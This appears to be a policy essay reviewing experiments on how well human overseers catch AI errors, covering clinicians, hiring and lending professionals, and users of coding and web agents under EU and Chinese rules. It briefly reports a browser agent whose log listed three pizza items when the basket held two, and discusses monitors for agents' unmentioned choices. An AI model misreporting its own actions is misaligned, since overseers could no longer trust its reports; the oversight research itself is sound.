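People who oversee AI systems catch some errors and miss many others, especially when a wrong result looks right. Lawmakers in China and the West both assume that a person with the power to intervene will notice an error and correct it. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Overseers do best when they know the subject well, have enough time and face an obvious fault, but a legal power to intervene does not provide any of these conditions.

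*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier research. Overseers need the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over themselves (they can't be exhausted, for example) and the will to do the job properly. A law can easily provide the means. But a loan officer with the authority to overrule any score may still fall short on the other three conditions when she has sixty refusals left to check at the end of the week.

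### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can often find out the right diagnosis. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. He sees this as Article 14 of the EU AI Act failing "in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent".

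The 45.5% figure comes from an experiment in China in which oversight mostly worked. Clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 scans, once alone and once with AI, two weeks apart. They were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with AI. The AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, so clinicians and AI did better together than either did alone. The clinicians reached the right answer in about two thirds of the cases the AI got wrong. Across 8,000 diagnoses, errors fell from about 1,000 to 290. In 132 of those 290, a clinician who had been right alone went along with a wrong AI diagnosis. These cases were 45.5% of the remaining errors but less than 2% of all diagnoses.

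Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The researchers had shown these clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, and each AI diagnosis came with a confidence level. Yet when the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, none recognised the bias in themselves, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

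Other doctors did much worse when the AI was wrong. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reported on a study in which doctors were right 85% to 93% of the time after correct advice, but only 24% to 26% of the time after incorrect advice. Accuracy after incorrect advice was similar with either of two kinds of explanation. The AI may make more errors on cases that doctors also find hard, so its advice may not explain the whole drop.

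Wrong AI advice can also affect how closely people look. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of breast cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely at those cases. An overseer who hasn't looked closely at a case can't correct the AI's error just by thinking harder about what she saw.

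### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

A larger experiment tested the people who would oversee hiring and lending systems under the EU AI Act. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

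The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account, and a "fair" one, which ignored them. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, either alone or with advice from one of the systems, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well.

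The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the former might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used the discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men, were biased against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Yet these overseers often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. This is a problem for lawmakers because telling the professionals to trust the AI less would not obviously have helped. They were already losing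 money by rejecting its advice, but still accepted enough of it to discriminate.

Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and the professionals earned only about five euros each. A real recruiter has more information and more to lose. But the follow-up interviews showed that participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. Higher stakes could make this problem worse. The AI Act doesn't require a lender's overseer to be independent, so she may well put the lender's interests first too.

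### People who supervise AI agents

Overseeing an agent is harder in one respect, because the overseer has to judge a whole piece of work rather than just a score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error that the automatic checks missed. Participants could read the code, test it and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

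Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Knowledge of the subject also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invoice agent, this suggests that the company should choose an overseer who knows its suppliers over one who is good with AI.

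Participants also paused more on tasks where they fixed the error, spending 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They were presumably reading or thinking during the pauses. The rate of keystrokes did not distinguish success from failure, so an employer would learn little about its overseers by counting keystrokes.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first of its three studies, each with 12 people, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant used the agent to order a pizza and some extras. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only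 two.

That mistake matters for China's rules on agents, which give users a right to know what an agent does on its own. If the invoice agent's log lists a payment to the regular supplier, the clerk will probably believe that the money went there, but she would have to check the bank account to be sure.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people repeatedly approve an agent's requests and stop paying close attention to them. Users have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while doing their own work, and approving is the quickest way to get back to that work.

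### Green's case against oversight rules

If overseers miss so much, requiring them could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2021) made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that these policies had little basis in evidence about what overseers can do.

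He argues that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. When people overrule algorithms, they often make the decision worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. China's Supreme People's Court also leaves decisions to judges, which protects defendants only if judges overrule the software for good reasons.

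Green also argues that oversight rules help keep flawed systems in use. An agency can answer every complaint about an algorithm's errors by saying that a human makes the final decision. Green replies that if the agency doesn't trust the algorithm without frequent corrections, it should improve it or stop using it. He finds the same evasion in a ruling by Wisconsin's highest court, which allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing but upheld one man's sentence because the score had made no difference to it. Risk scores are useful only if they can change sentences, in which case they have to be good enough to justify the sentences that result.

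The third part of his argument is about blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match by facial recognition software. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but they hadn't chosen the software.

Doctors may face similar treatment. In an interview with the managed healthcare journal AJMC (2026), the researcher Bernstein described an experiment in which mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist who missed something had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's opinion. The radiologist is the one in court, even though the management of a busy hospital may decide how many times radiologists read each scan.

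Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes an AI system look safe by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does. They also object to the word "loop". A remotely controlled robot sends information to its operator and receives instructions back, but nothing similar happens when a bank refuses a loan. This objection is fair, but the wording is hardly the main problem. More usefully, they recommend asking what effect the human in the loop has and what evidence there is for it. The same questions should be asked of official assurances that AI is "always under human control".

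Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. When the AI alone was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance. If this holds generally, the argument that human oversight improves accuracy becomes weaker as AI improves.

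This standard is demanding, however, because a hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better on a given case. The Chinese knee study also shows that doctors and software together can do better than either alone. Lawmakers have reasons for oversight other than accuracy, too. A shopkeeper who is refused a loan may want a person to listen to her explanation and answer for the decision, even if that person predicts defaults no better than the software.

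Green's argument is strongest against rules that remove other protections when a human reviews the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 24 of China's data law, California's regulations and the American memo on federal hiring all do this to some extent. The argument also applies to China's rule that lets banks use a poorly explainable model if a person makes the final decision, since that person can't explain the model either. It is weaker against Article 14 of the AI Act, because having an overseer doesn't excuse the provider from the Act's other requirements.

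### Training, time and better screens

The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that better training, the usual remedy proposed for poor oversight, doesn't prevent automation bias. It describes a trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of lessons on how chatbots work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases.

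All 44 physicians in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial can show that trained doctors are still vulnerable to automation bias, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Green also reads the older research as showing that training reduces some forms of automation bias without eliminating it. Lenders should still train their loan officers, but they can't rely on training alone.

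More time per case would probably help more, and the easiest way to provide it is to check fewer cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave teachers and other experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline results or known weaknesses of the AI. A loan officer reviewing 300 refusals could likewise check only the 30 closest to the threshold, but she would then miss a gross error in an application with a very low score.

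Another remedy is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, and Bernstein expects that reading a scan twice would reduce radiologists' legal liability. But if a loan officer has to assess every application before she sees the score, the software saves the bank almost no work.

Screens designed to help people check an AI agent's work have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They also tended to accept wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

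Designers can also use a second AI to direct people's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring systems can find important choices that an agent didn't mention to its user, and point to the evidence. For the invoice agent, such a monitor might flag that the agent had assumed a new bank account was genuine. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that withholds unreliable predictions from clinicians. The researchers in the Chinese knee study estimated in a simulation that a similar approach would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. Both approaches make the overseer depend on a second AI, which somebody also has to check.

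### Authority and feedback

An overseer with formal authority may still feel that using it is pointless. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. New interface features made the work more varied and let the tutors share cases with each other, but their doubts remained. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

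Telling overseers how they did seems to help. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Banks and employers would struggle to give equally good feedback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which software scores recorded job interviews, and lists the later performance of the people hired among the outcomes. But the employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, a bank learns when a borrower defaults, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid. A loan officer who learns only from her bad loans will become more cautious, which does not help applicants the software has wrongly rejected.

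### Checking the organisation instead of the reviewer

Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. A government agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process before using the algorithm. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, similarly calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system, with clear guidelines on when to override the AI and continuous monitoring of the results.

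China's ethics review already resembles the first half of Green's proposal. But its committees ask whether users can intervene, not whether users are likely to notice when they should, and the public has no part in the decision.

Institutional checks are also difficult because it is hard to tell whether oversight has worked. Surgery can confirm that a ligament was torn, but there is no comparable test of who should have got a job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a court would struggle to decide whether automation bias had influenced an overseer without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the unbiased decision depends on a view of fairness, and EU discrimination law may treat fairness differently from the provider's statistics. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but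 not whether she can catch an error.

Planting errors for overseers to find, as the Spanish guide to Article 14 recommends, would partly test whether oversight works. It would show how often an overseer catches clear mistakes, but not how she handles cases on which reasonable people disagree. A regulator could ask a bank how often its overseers catch the planted errors.

### What this means for users, overseers and stop buttons

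Speed and volume weaken all three of the main arrangements, but in different ways.

| Arrangement | What speed does | What volume does |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision of an agent's user (China) | The agent may have sent the money before she reads about it | After forty requests in a day, she approves without reading |
| The trained overseer (Article 14) | She has too few seconds per file to form her own view | A rare error is hard to find among hundreds of correct results |
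| An emergency stop | The damage may be complete before anyone presses the button | Frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore the alarm |

The Chinese agent rules work best when the user has only a few decisions to make, such as those about new bank accounts and large sums. Each request for approval should also show evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the account number on the supplier's last ten invoices, because the agent's own summary may contain the error the user is meant to catch.

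The evidence suggests that an overseer under Article 14 would do better with fewer files, knowledge of lending and regular tests with planted errors. The Act requires only the knowledge, as part of the overseer's competence. The Act also mentions awareness of automation bias, but this has the weakest support, since both the Chinese clinicians and the European recruiters had received warnings.

An emergency stop has an advantage over the other two, because people usually need it when something has visibly gone wrong. The participants in the coding experiment readily noticed failures that the automatic checks had flagged. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people may soon trust an agent again after seeing it fail.

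A stop button also doesn't help with errors that nobody notices, and frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Companies therefore also need automatic limits that work even when no one is paying attention. For example, delaying payments to new accounts would help the clerk more than a better button, because it would give her time to notice that she needs to stop one.
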